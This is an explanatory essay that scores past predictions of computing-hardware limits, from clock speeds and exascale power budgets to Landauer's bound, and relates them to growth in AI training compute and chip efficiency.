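In 1989 Intel forecast that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 megahertz. The actual speed was about six times that, and Intel's Patrick Gelsinger told a conference in 2001 that the company had clearly underestimated the gains. He then predicted, in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 gigahertz (GHz) and perform over a trillion operations per second.

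The same talk gave good reason to doubt the clock-speed forecast. Gelsinger had extended the trends in size, voltage and frequency to 2008 and found that the power would be "excessive and prohibitively large for any practical application". Intel's six-core desktop processor of 2010 had 1.17 billion transistors and ran at 3.3 GHz. The transistor forecast was good, but the clock-speed forecast was six to nine times too high. Processors did pass a trillion operations per second by 2010, but they were graphics processors running at well under 2 GHz.

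Other forecasts from the period were lower but made the same mistake. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted that Intel's new Pentium 4 design would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years. The website made this extrapolation itself, reasoning that another ninefold increase was realistic because the previous design had sped up by about that much. Intel itself was pursuing 10 GHz by 2011, according to TweakTown, and TechSpot reports that Tejas, a planned successor to the Pentium 4, was meant to start at 7 GHz or more. Intel unveiled Tejas in early 2003 and shelved it on May 7, 2004. The Pentium 4 never got past 3.8 GHz.

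The industry's shared roadmap was no more accurate. According to Markov, it at first predicted 10 GHz for the 45-nanometre generation, but those chips ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Markov says the forecasters assumed solutions long before anyone had developed them and overlooked important limits. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 GHz in short bursts, so clock speeds have less than doubled in two decades.

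The more cautious Byte article of 1997 predicted that progress might level off within the next decade at a clock speed of 1 GHz, a supply of 1 volt, features just below 0.1 µm and over 100 million transistors. In 2011 its author called this as close to a bullseye as one can hope for, since the predicted feature size and clock speed were within an order of magnitude of the real values for 2010. That is a generous standard, because clock speeds went about three times higher than predicted, features became about three times smaller, and the largest chips had at least ten times as many transistors. The voltage prediction was nearly exact, and the article gave the right reason for it, which was the leakage that Furber described.

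Byte also reported that the roadmap of the time suggested growth in clock speeds would slow around 1 GHz by 2010. Within a few years, the industry's consensus forecast went from about three times too low to about three times too high. Processors reached 1 GHz in 2000, ten years before the roadmap's date, which probably made further warnings about power easier to ignore.

### More arithmetic in each cycle

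Gelsinger's talk also described a solution, which was to add more processors to a chip instead of building a larger one. It cited Pollack's rule, named after an Intel engineer, that a new processor design with twice the area delivers only about 1.4 times the performance. Two copies of the old design take up the same area and deliver nearly twice the performance if there is enough separate work for both.

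Running several cores (complete processors on one chip) more slowly also saves power. Suppose two cores each run at half the original frequency, which lets the voltage fall by 20%. Together they do as much work as one core at full speed, and by the formula above they use 2 × ½ × 0.8² = 0.64 times the power. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the extra wiring and coordination add some overhead, but usually not much.

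Adding cores speeds up a program only if its work can be divided among them. By Amdahl's law, if 5% of a program's work must be done one step after another, the program can never run more than 20 times faster than on one core, however many cores it gets. Word processors gain little from a hundred cores, but AI training gains a lot because most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate the entries of the result independently.

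Graphics processors take this furthest, with thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) compares leading supercomputers from 2008 to 2022. Clock speeds barely changed, and the graphics processors ran slower than the ordinary processors in the same machines. But the number of operations per cycle rose sharply once supercomputers began using graphics processors, and the energy per operation fell more than 100-fold.

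Lower-precision arithmetic gave another large gain. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, and shorter numbers also take less energy to move. The A100 can perform 16 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, shows the effect on a complete problem. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, lists it in *Highlights* (2022) at 1.102 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard test, which uses 64-bit numbers to solve a huge set of equations. On a version that does most of the work with shorter numbers and then corrects the answer, Frontier reached 6.86 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about six times as fast.

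### Dark silicon

Some researchers expected power to stop this approach too. If transistors shrink while voltage and clock speed stay fixed, each circuit's power falls by a factor of κ because its capacitance falls. But κ² times as many circuits fit in the same area, so the heat from that area rises by a factor of κ. On a fixed power budget, the share of the chip that can work at full speed then falls by about 30% with each generation, to under a fifth after five generations. The rest, which engineers call dark silicon, has to stay switched off.

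The best-known study of the problem is by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2011). Markov cites detailed studies with similar results. He also repeats a stronger forecast, that the effect would soon black out 99% of the chip, and mentions that executives at Microsoft and IBM had declared the end of the multicore era.

That era didn't end. Server processors now have well over a hundred cores, and AI chips do arithmetic across large parts of their area at once. The main error in the calculation was assuming a fixed power budget. In 2014 Markov gave a range of 0.1 to 100 watts for modern chips. Nvidia rates the A100 of 2020 at 400 watts and the B200 of 2024 at about 1,000, and liquid cooling can now remove most of the B200's heat. Kogge and Dally list the ability to cool 500-watt chips among the developments they and their colleagues failed to foresee in 2008. Designers also filled much of the extra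 area with memory, which Gelsinger estimated uses at most a tenth as much power as logic.

Power per transistor has still fallen too slowly to offset the growth in transistor counts. The B200 has 3.9 times as many transistors as the A100 and uses 2.5 times as much power, so power per transistor fell by only about a third. Under Dennard scaling, a chip of the same area would have used no more power than its predecessor. Phone chips also contain many specialized circuits, such as those for video or photographs, that are off most of the time. Those circuits can fairly be called dark silicon, but chips as a whole are nowhere near 99% dark.

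### The exascale power study

In 2007 DARPA asked a group of experts led by Peter Kogge whether a computer could perform 10^18 FLOP/s by 2015, a thousand times the record at the time. The machine had to use no more than 20 megawatts (MW) and fit in 500 racks. At that speed, every picojoule (10^-12 joules) used per operation adds one megawatt, so each operation could use at most 20 picojoules.

The main difficulty was moving data, not arithmetic. Kogge (2011) wrote in *The Tops in Flops* that the arithmetic circuits needed about 70 picojoules per operation and would need only 5 to 10 within a decade. But an operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and puts out a third, and moving those nearly 200 bits to and from memory takes far more energy. Kogge expected a conventional design to need a total of 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation by 2015, or one to ten gigawatts for the whole machine.

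Bill Dally, then at Stanford, therefore designed a machine from scratch for the study. Each chip had 742 simple cores running at 1.5 GHz and half a volt, with memory attached directly to it. The machine would have needed 583 racks and 67 MW. Kogge thought even this was too optimistic because it assumed programs would rarely need data from distant memory. He mentioned a later study's estimate of about 500 MW.

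Other accounts of the 2008 study give higher numbers. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021) cites over 600 MW with existing technology and over 150 MW for a stripped-down machine with the technology projected for 2015. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Kogge's 67 MW. Kogge's figure is the better basis for comparison because it describes a specific design and he has given it consistently since *Exascale Computing* (Kogge, 2009).

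In 2022, Frontier became the first machine to pass 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard test. TOP500's *June 2022* (2022) gives its efficiency as 52.23 billion FLOP/s per watt. Dividing its speed by its efficiency gives a power draw of 21.1 MW, or about 19 MW for each 10^18 FLOP/s. Frontier met the power target seven years late and used less than a third of the power the study's best design would have needed for the same speed.

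The 67 MW estimate was quite accurate for its own design. Kogge and Dally note that Summit, a 2018 supercomputer, was almost exactly as efficient as Dally's design, so enlarging it 6.7 times would have given 10^18 FLOP/s at about 67 MW. They had underestimated the improvement available from wider graphics processors, several pieces of silicon in one package, and better networks and cooling. Frontier needed only 74 cabinets for its processors, though each cabinet could draw up to 400 kilowatts. The US Department of Energy had also spent more than $300 million over eight years to help six companies reduce power use and improve reliability. Morgan estimates in *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction* that a machine of this speed without graphics processors would need about 80 MW.

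Kogge's longer-range forecasts were mixed. In 2009 he said that ordinary progress would produce an exascale machine "at best 2020ish", which was about right. Two years later he wrote that such a machine might not be possible in the foreseeable future. The most accurate forecast came from JASON, which judged in April 2013 that a machine with a peak of 10^18 FLOP/s within 20 MW was likely in 6 to 10 years but would be short of memory.

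Memory was the weak point. Kogge and Dally found that, relative to computing speed, memory capacity had fallen more than tenfold since 2008 and the rate of moving data to and from memory had fallen more than threefold. The same machines are far less efficient on a test with scattered data, because the processors have to wait for it. The 2008 warning still largely applies to such programs. However, a compute threshold counts only arithmetic operations, which now take much less energy.

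Kogge and Dally make a similar new prediction, that 10^21 FLOP/s on the standard test will not be feasible by 2036. They expect a 64-bit operation to take 2 to 3 picojoules by then, so the arithmetic alone would use 2 to 3 gigawatts at that speed. But they think a thousandfold gain may be possible on real applications, partly through specialized circuits and numbers with fewer bits.

### Landauer, the speed of light and Lloyd

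Nobody has broken any of the limits that follow directly from physics, but most are too far away to have stopped anyone. Landauer's limit is the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of information. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so two possible states become one. This lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, and the surroundings must take up at least that much entropy as heat. At temperature T the heat is therefore at least kT ln 2, or 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Frontier used about 19 picojoules per operation, nearly 7 billion times the minimum for erasing one bit. One operation involves many bits, but even if it had to erase 10,000 of them, Frontier would still be using several hundred thousand times the minimum.

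Also, the limit doesn't apply to a computer that never erases information. Markov describes experimental superconducting circuits, cooled to 4 kelvin, that use less than kT ln 2 of energy per step by working reversibly. They apparently don't scale to large sizes, and they don't violate Landauer's principle, which experimenters confirmed in 2012.

Chips are much closer to the limit set by the speed of light. Electronic Design's *Tiny Transistors! Giant Molecules! Moore's Law Crashes Into The Laws of Physics* (2012) calculates that light travels 6 centimetres in one cycle of a 5 GHz clock. At the 30 GHz that Gelsinger predicted, it would travel one centimetre, less than the width of many processors. Real signals are slower than light because thin wires have high resistance, and in chips with features smaller than about 0.25 µm, wires have generally limited speed more than transistors have.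 Moore named the speed of light and the size of atoms as the two obstacles he saw no way around, according to McKenzie (2023) in Physics World.

Markov singles out a related limit, which David Fisher derived in 1988, as one of the few that are reasonably tight. It assumes an unlimited number of processors filling space, with signals that travel a fixed distance per time step. After t time steps, only processors within a distance proportional to t can have contributed to the answer. There are about t³ of those, and each has done at most t operations, so together they have done at most about t⁴. A calculation that needs T operations therefore takes at least about T^(1/4) time steps, or T^(1/3) if the processors lie on a flat surface. Adding processors helps less and less, and stacking chips in layers brings a modest gain.

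Seth Lloyd's bounds of 2000 are at the other extreme. They rest on a rule of quantum mechanics that a faster step requires more energy. The time a step takes multiplied by its energy must be at least about ħ, or 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer that could use all the energy in one kilogram of matter (mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules) could perform up to roughly 10⁵¹ steps per second. Frontier weighs many tonnes and performs about 10¹⁸. According to Markov, Lloyd's bounds would allow Moore's law to continue for 150 years and a similar calculation by another physicist would allow 600, compared with 10 to 20 in the industry's roadmap at the time.

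Markov concludes that limits derived from first principles are usually too loose to matter, while limits on a particular technology are close enough to matter but engineers can often get around them. Tight limits are rare because a useful limit would have to allow for improvements that nobody has made yet. The end of Dennard scaling fits this pattern. It was caused by the thermal energy kT, which also appears in Landauer's limit, but kT mattered only because chips used a particular kind of switch and had to run fast. Anyone working from Landauer's limit alone would have expected voltages to keep falling for decades.

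### The predictions and their outcomes

Some of these are forecasts of growth instead of limits, so the table marks them as reached or not reached.

| Prediction | Made in | Outcome | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 (Landauer) | 1961 | Held | Frontier uses about 7 billion times this per operation |
| Processors run at over 250 MHz in 2000 (Intel, cited by Gelsinger) | 1989 | Reached | About 6 times faster |
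| Supply voltage levels off at about 1 volt (Byte) | 1997 | Bypassed | Still about 1 volt; energy per operation kept falling |
| Clocks level off at about 1 GHz (Byte) | 1997 | Passed | Stalled at 3 to 4 GHz |
| 8 to 10 GHz by 2005 (AnandTech) | About 2000 | Not reached | 3.8 GHz |
| 10 GHz in the 45 nm generation (industry roadmap, cited by Markov) | About 2000 | Not reached | 3 to 4 GHz |
| Energy limits the speed of any computer (Lloyd) | 2000 | Held | Over 30 orders of magnitude away |
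| 20 to 30 GHz by 2010 (Gelsinger) | 2001 | Not reached | 6 to 9 times too high |
| No machine with 10^18 FLOP/s within 20 MW by 2015 (Kogge's group) | 2008 | Held | First achieved in 2022, at 19 MW per 10^18 FLOP/s |
| 67 MW for 10^18 FLOP/s with the best design (Kogge's group) | 2008 | Passed | 3.5 times less power by 2022 |
| 99% of a chip soon dark (cited by Markov) | By 2014 | Bypassed | Power per area still limits chips; budgets rose to about 1,000 watts |
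| 10^18 FLOP/s within 20 MW in 6 to 10 years (JASON) | 2013 | Reached | About 9 years |

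## How often have predictions of hardware limits been right?

In a sample of 22 predictions of hardware limits, between about a quarter and a half were right, depending on how one scores limits that held without stopping progress. The sample is small and not random, and nobody seems to have published a systematic count.

### A tally of 22 predictions

*The future of magnetic data storage technology*, a 2000 paper by the IBM researchers Thompson and Best, comes closest to counting how often such predictions held. It reviews three predictions of the maximum density of a magnetic disk, which were 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch. By 2000, the best disks had nearly a hundred times the highest predicted density. Thompson and Best called such attempts "dismal failures" and noted that each had started from a perceived engineering limit. They then predicted that flat recording could reach 100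 to 200 gigabits per square inch, and that the industry would get there in under five years at its current pace. Flat recording did stop at about 100 gigabits per square inch, but upright recording then exceeded that density.

The table adds these four cases to the 18 predicted limits already described.

| Kind of limit | Held | Bypassed | Passed | Right if bypassed counts as failure | Right if bypassed counts as success |
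|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any possible machine | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Size or density in one technology | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Speed, voltage or power in one technology | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Pace of progress, or what is possible by a given date | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 12 | 5 of 22 (23%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |

Only the limits in the first row, Landauer's and Lloyd's, are strictly physical. No machine has come near either of them, and without them the scores fall to 3 of 20 and 8 of 20. One of those three, Hoeneisen and Mead's floor of 0.02 µm, counts as held because gates have nearly stopped getting shorter, but one could call it bypassed because transistor counts kept rising. The table has no economic limits because people who expected rising costs to end progress rarely named the cost at which it would end.

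Which score to use depends on the decision. A chip designer in 1997 needed to know that supply voltages would stop falling at about 1 volt, even though other improvements would make up for it. A legislator setting a compute threshold should use the lower score, because computing kept getting cheaper in all 22 cases.

Forecasts of growth, which the table leaves out, were not much more accurate. Hardware reached two of the five described earlier, and the three it missed were all forecasts of clock speed made around 2000.

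### Why the tally is unreliable

Most of these cases are known because somebody enjoyed retelling them, and people retell failed predictions of a limit more often than correct ones. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson puts his own record on Moore's law at 38 to 0 but doesn't list the 38 predictions. One of the articles quoted there appeared in April 2004, a month before Intel shelved its 7 GHz processor. His record need not count the end of rising clock speeds as a loss, because Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip.

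Forecasts can also change in retelling. Semiconductor Engineering quotes Gelsinger in April 2002 as expecting 10 billion transistors on a processor by 2010, but in his 2001 talk he predicted one billion. The 2001 figure was very accurate, while the one quoted from 2002 was nearly nine times too high.

A fairer test would start from a list fixed in advance. Albright (2002) did this in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, using the hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. These forecasts were about inventions, however, and no similar list of predicted limits seems to exist.

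Many predictions are too vague to score. The Computer History Museum cites a survey in which only a quarter of semiconductor business leaders expected Moore's law to continue "for the foreseeable future", which sets no date. Others are conditional. Levinson (2002), in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, wrote that optical lithography would need a successor at the 45-nanometre generation unless an invention significantly changed the technology. Optics & Photonics News' *A roadmap for optical lithography* observed in 2010 that the industry had crossed that threshold "without fanfare". Immersion lithography was arguably the invention Levinson allowed for, but Intel reached 45 nanometres without it.

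A limit can also go untested because nobody needs to reach it. According to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, the industry has postponed several milestones on its roadmap, partly because better packaging has made it less urgent to place components closer together.

The 22 cases are also not independent. Five concern magnetic disks, five concern the size of transistors and their insulators, and three concern the same lithography formula. The predictions about voltage, clock speed and dark silicon all concern the end of Dennard scaling, so the 22 predictions amount to perhaps seven separate tests. The forecasts also affect the outcome. Mollick (2006) describes how companies turn Moore's law into production goals and then treat meeting those goals as evidence for the law.

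Finally, people mean different things by "Moore's law". Moore said in 1995 that the term had come to cover almost any semiconductor trend that looks straight on a logarithmic chart. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2021 that the law had ended, he was roughly right if it refers to transistors per square millimetre but wrong if it refers to transistors per package.

### Forecasts tested against data

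Economists and physicists have tested technology forecasts more rigorously, but for costs instead of limits. In a method called hindcasting, they fit a trend to the data available at some past date and compare the resulting forecast with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for forecasting the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology. It used data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Under the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. One of the other formulas fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers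 removed it from the final comparison.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−mt) while cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to (cumulative production)^(−m/g), which is Wright's law. The laws' predictions would differ if production suddenly sped up, because only Wright's law would then predict a faster fall in cost. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and found that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

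Nagy and colleagues measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, so predicting double the actual cost counts the same as predicting half of it. The square root of this error grew by about 0.025 for each year they forecast ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

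Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year it moves by the average trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

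τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. They tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on six years of data. The errors grew over the forecast period much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

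In their data, the price of a transistor fell about 39% a year, with yearly shocks of roughly a quarter. Under their full formula, the forecast price after ten years is about 150 times lower, with a two-in-three chance that it will be between 47 and 470 times lower. A decade without a fall would be more than four standard deviations from the forecast. A forecaster relying on this would have thought a new chip generation very unlikely to make transistors more expensive, as TSMC's 2-nanometre generation apparently has.

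The choice of data may have made sudden stops look rarer than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

### Extrapolating trends and asking experts

These studies support extrapolating cost trends over a decade or so, with wide margins, but they don't support extrapolating every trend. By 2002, clock speeds had doubled nearly every 18 months for about 15 years. Semiconductor Engineering notes that continuing that trend to 2010 gives roughly 10 GHz, about three times the actual speed. Cost is easier to extrapolate because it reflects every way of improving a product. When clock speeds stalled, for example, extra cores still made computing cheaper. The programmer Dan Luu graded the published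 predictions of well-known futurists and found that those who applied one big idea to everything, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, did badly.

Expert forecasts can also be unreliable. Farmer and Lafond mention shared information, herding and vested interests, and point out that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison in which extrapolated experience curves, which are based on Wright's law, predicted energy costs better than experts did. It also describes a better way to use experts, in which researchers asked them how complex and customized a technology's components were, then looked up how fast the costs of similar technologies had fallen. For three energy technologies, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with the actual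 costs.

None of these studies tested how well experts predict walls.

### The rising cost of each doubling

Getting past limits has taken more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the semiconductor research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number grew 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, therefore fell 18-fold, or by half every ten years.

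The size of the fall depends on which spending is included. Other reasonable choices for the whole industry give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel gives 347-fold, but that is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. If the early figures miss companies that later disappeared, the true fall was smaller. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version published in 2020.

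Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. *Must-Read* argues that there is no reason to expect both doublings to take the same number of people. That is a fair objection to theories of economic growth that treat a constant percentage as normal, but a chipmaker has to pay for the extra researchers either way.

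The industry could afford more research because its sales kept growing. If research effort had stayed at its 2014 level while productivity kept halving every ten years, the doubling time would have gone from two years to four by about 2024. Productivity would probably have fallen more slowly, though, since fewer of the easy ideas would have been used up. So progress can slow when the money stops growing, even without reaching a particular technical limit.

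Factory costs show the same trend. Chip History mentions Intel plants that cost $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion in the mid-1990s. McKenzie puts the cost of TSMC's 2-nanometre plant at $33 billion, and counts only four companies still able to develop the most advanced chips. In *The end of the road(map)*, van Gerven reports that Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, predicted in 2007 that economics would stop transistors from shrinking before physics did.

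### Past walls fell, so will the next one?

Moore said in 2015 that he could never see more than a couple of chip generations ahead before hitting some kind of wall, "but those walls keep receding". The limits predicted for disks have receded too. Frey and Sun point out that even the projected limit on disk density has grown exponentially, from 2 megabits per square inch to 100 gigabits or more. Throughout this rise of about 50,000-fold, engineers kept saying that the end was near.

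This record justifies some distrust of experts who can't see a way past a limit, because engineers have often found one. It is much weaker evidence that no final limit exists, though people infer from it that engineers will overcome the next one too. Suppose transistor density will stop growing in 2035. The history up to today would look the same as if density were going to grow until 2085, because in both cases engineers have overcome every earlier limit. In 2003, the same argument would have supported predicting that clock speeds would keep rising, but their growth largely stopped within a few years.

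The usual reply is that exponentials must end. Moore agreed, but the title of his 2003 talk, listed by the Computer History Museum, added that "forever" can be delayed. The reply is correct, but it gives no date without a specific quantity, such as the number of transistors that fit in a single flat layer, for which a rough date is possible. At 313 million per square millimetre, each transistor takes up about 3,200 square nanometres. If each could fit in a square 2 nanometres wide, barely ten silicon atoms across, the layer would hold 800 times as many. That is fewer than ten doublings, which would take under 20 years at the old pace and nearly 60 at the pace of the past five years. Growth in flat density therefore has to end this century.

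Manufacturers could still stack transistors in layers, as they already do with flash memory. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes the history of Intel's chips as a series of S-curves, in which growth speeds up, levels off and then starts again with a new technique. On this view both sides are partly right, because each technique reaches its limit and progress continues only if another is ready. Whether a successor exists therefore matters more than how many predicted limits have been passed. In 1977 optical lithography could still be improved in several ways, and X-rays were a possible successor. Now even Hutcheson, of the 38–0 record, reports in *Are there no more wavelengths?* (2026) that lithographers wonder whether extreme ultraviolet is the last wavelength, which would in effect end Moore's law.

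### What the accurate predictions had in common

The predictions that failed usually treated something adjustable as fixed, such as the aperture of a lens, the electric field an insulator could withstand, the leakage designers would accept or the power a chip could use. The better ones concerned something engineers could not adjust, such as the thermal voltage that stopped supply voltages from falling, but even these were reliable only for the specific quantity predicted.

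The best forecasters also listed the ways around a limit and estimated how much each would help. Moore did this for chips in 1975, and Thompson and Best did it for disks. They calculated that simply shrinking everything would fail at about 40 gigabits per square inch, then considered what else designers could change. Magnetically harder materials could raise the switching field two to four times. Bits were 16 times as wide across the track as they were long, and reducing that ratio to 4 would allow larger, more stable grains. Better error correction might double the density again. Assuming only part of these gains, they settled on 100 to 200 gigabits per square inch. They thought upright recording might add another factor of two to four, which proved a little low.

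They also expected growth to slow, not stop. Disk density had been growing 60% a year since 1991. Since 2005 it has grown only around 12 to 15% a year, from about 100 gigabits to well over 1,000. The other successful predictions about pace, by Moore and by Kogge's group, were similarly modest. Such predictions are more useful for judging how long a compute threshold will last, because they give a rate of change instead of a final value.

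## What limits are predicted for AI hardware now?

Forecasters now predict several limits, with dates from 2026 to the 2040s. The nearest mostly concern money, electricity, chip supply and the time it takes to move data. The furthest is the energy that ordinary transistors and wires need. Growth in AI computing did slow, as earlier forecasts of a wall predicted, but it remained very fast.

### Two earlier forecasts of a wall

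In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues used 1,058 research papers to estimate how much more computing it would take to improve results on standard tests. (Neil Thompson of MIT is not the Intel engineer who predicted the end of silicon dioxide.) The researchers noted that the computing power behind leading systems had grown about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, mostly because developers ran more chips for longer, which raises costs almost as fast as compute.

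*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* estimated how much computing it would take to reduce the best error rate on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, from 11.5% to 5%. One formula gave about 10^28 FLOP, which was 100,000 times as much computing as before and would cost $100 billion. A second formula, which fitted the past data about equally well, gave 10^36 FLOP. The paper said anyone was unlikely to pay for either. It concluded that computing needs would "soon" hold back progress unless methods became much more efficient, but it gave no date, so nobody can strictly score the forecast. Growth in training compute did slow. *Trends in AI*, a set of charts from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, or about 10,000-fold in total. At the old pace, it would have been a million-fold.

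Lohn and Musser (2022) concluded in *AI and Compute* that growth in the compute of the largest AI models would fall below its earlier trend within two to three years and might have done so already. They wrote for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and started from a trend that OpenAI had published in 2018, in which this compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. At constant prices, a model on this trend would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027. By December 2025, a single model would also need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

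As predicted, training compute fell below the trend. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its date. The trend implied about 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2021, but GPT-4 used only around 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*.

The policy advice Lohn and Musser drew from this has held up less well. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and less on scale, and advised governments to invest in talent instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing. Developers kept increasing their spending, and training compute has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. A later CSET study reported that growth "appears to be slowing".

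### Operations per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* averages performance per dollar across all AI chips sold each quarter, weighted by spending. Since 2023, this average has risen about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to the newer Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, so the exact rate depends on the method.

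A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, or 49% a year.

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. Compute thresholds count operations regardless of the length of the numbers, so price-performance measured that way has risen faster than 49% a year whenever developers have switched to shorter numbers.

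Chip prices also include profit, so stronger competition could make operations cheaper without any technical progress. On Epoch AI's scale, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.3 and Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9. Much of the gap between those two exists because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites studies in which operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years since. Epoch AI puts the gain for graphics processors used in AI at 28% a year from 2010 to 2024, nearly the same as the post-2000 rate. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 7.2 times as many as the A100, on 2.5 times the power. It therefore performs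 2.9 times as many operations per joule, a similar gain of 30% a year over the four years between the two chips.

### Where the gains came from

The same two chips show how little of the recent gain came from smaller transistors.

| Source of the gain from the A100 to the B200 | Approximate factor in peak speed |
|---|---|
| Transistors packed more densely | 2 |
| A second piece of silicon in the package | 2 |
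| Faster clock and more arithmetic per transistor | 1.8 |
| Subtotal, at 16 bits | 7 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 |
| Total | 29 |

Packaging joins several pieces of silicon and their memory into one unit. This saves time and energy because data travel a shorter distance, but it doesn't make the silicon cheaper.

Lower precision made the biggest difference, though developers don't get the full gain in practice. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that a large Llama model trained 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. The gain also depends on the format. In one comparison, a rival 4-bit format needed 36% more training text than Nvidia's to reach the same result. This source of gains is also running out, because developers have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and can halve the number only twice more before reaching a single bit.

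Most of the growth in training compute comes from larger clusters, which don't make each operation cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in compute. Measured in doublings, about a quarter of the growth came from better hardware per dollar and three quarters from higher spending. If chips stopped improving, training compute could still grow 3.5-fold a year as long as developers could keep raising their budgets at that rate.

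Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

### How efficient ordinary chips can become

Ho and colleagues estimated the highest energy efficiency that ordinary chips could reach. They added two energy costs for each 4-bit operation:

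energy = (energy per switch × transistors switched) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

For the first term, they started from Landauer's limit and allowed for the extra energy a transistor needs to be reliable, which gave between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each cycle. They therefore used a lower bound of 30 switches, and an upper bound of 3,000 because real processors need many more transistors to control the arithmetic.

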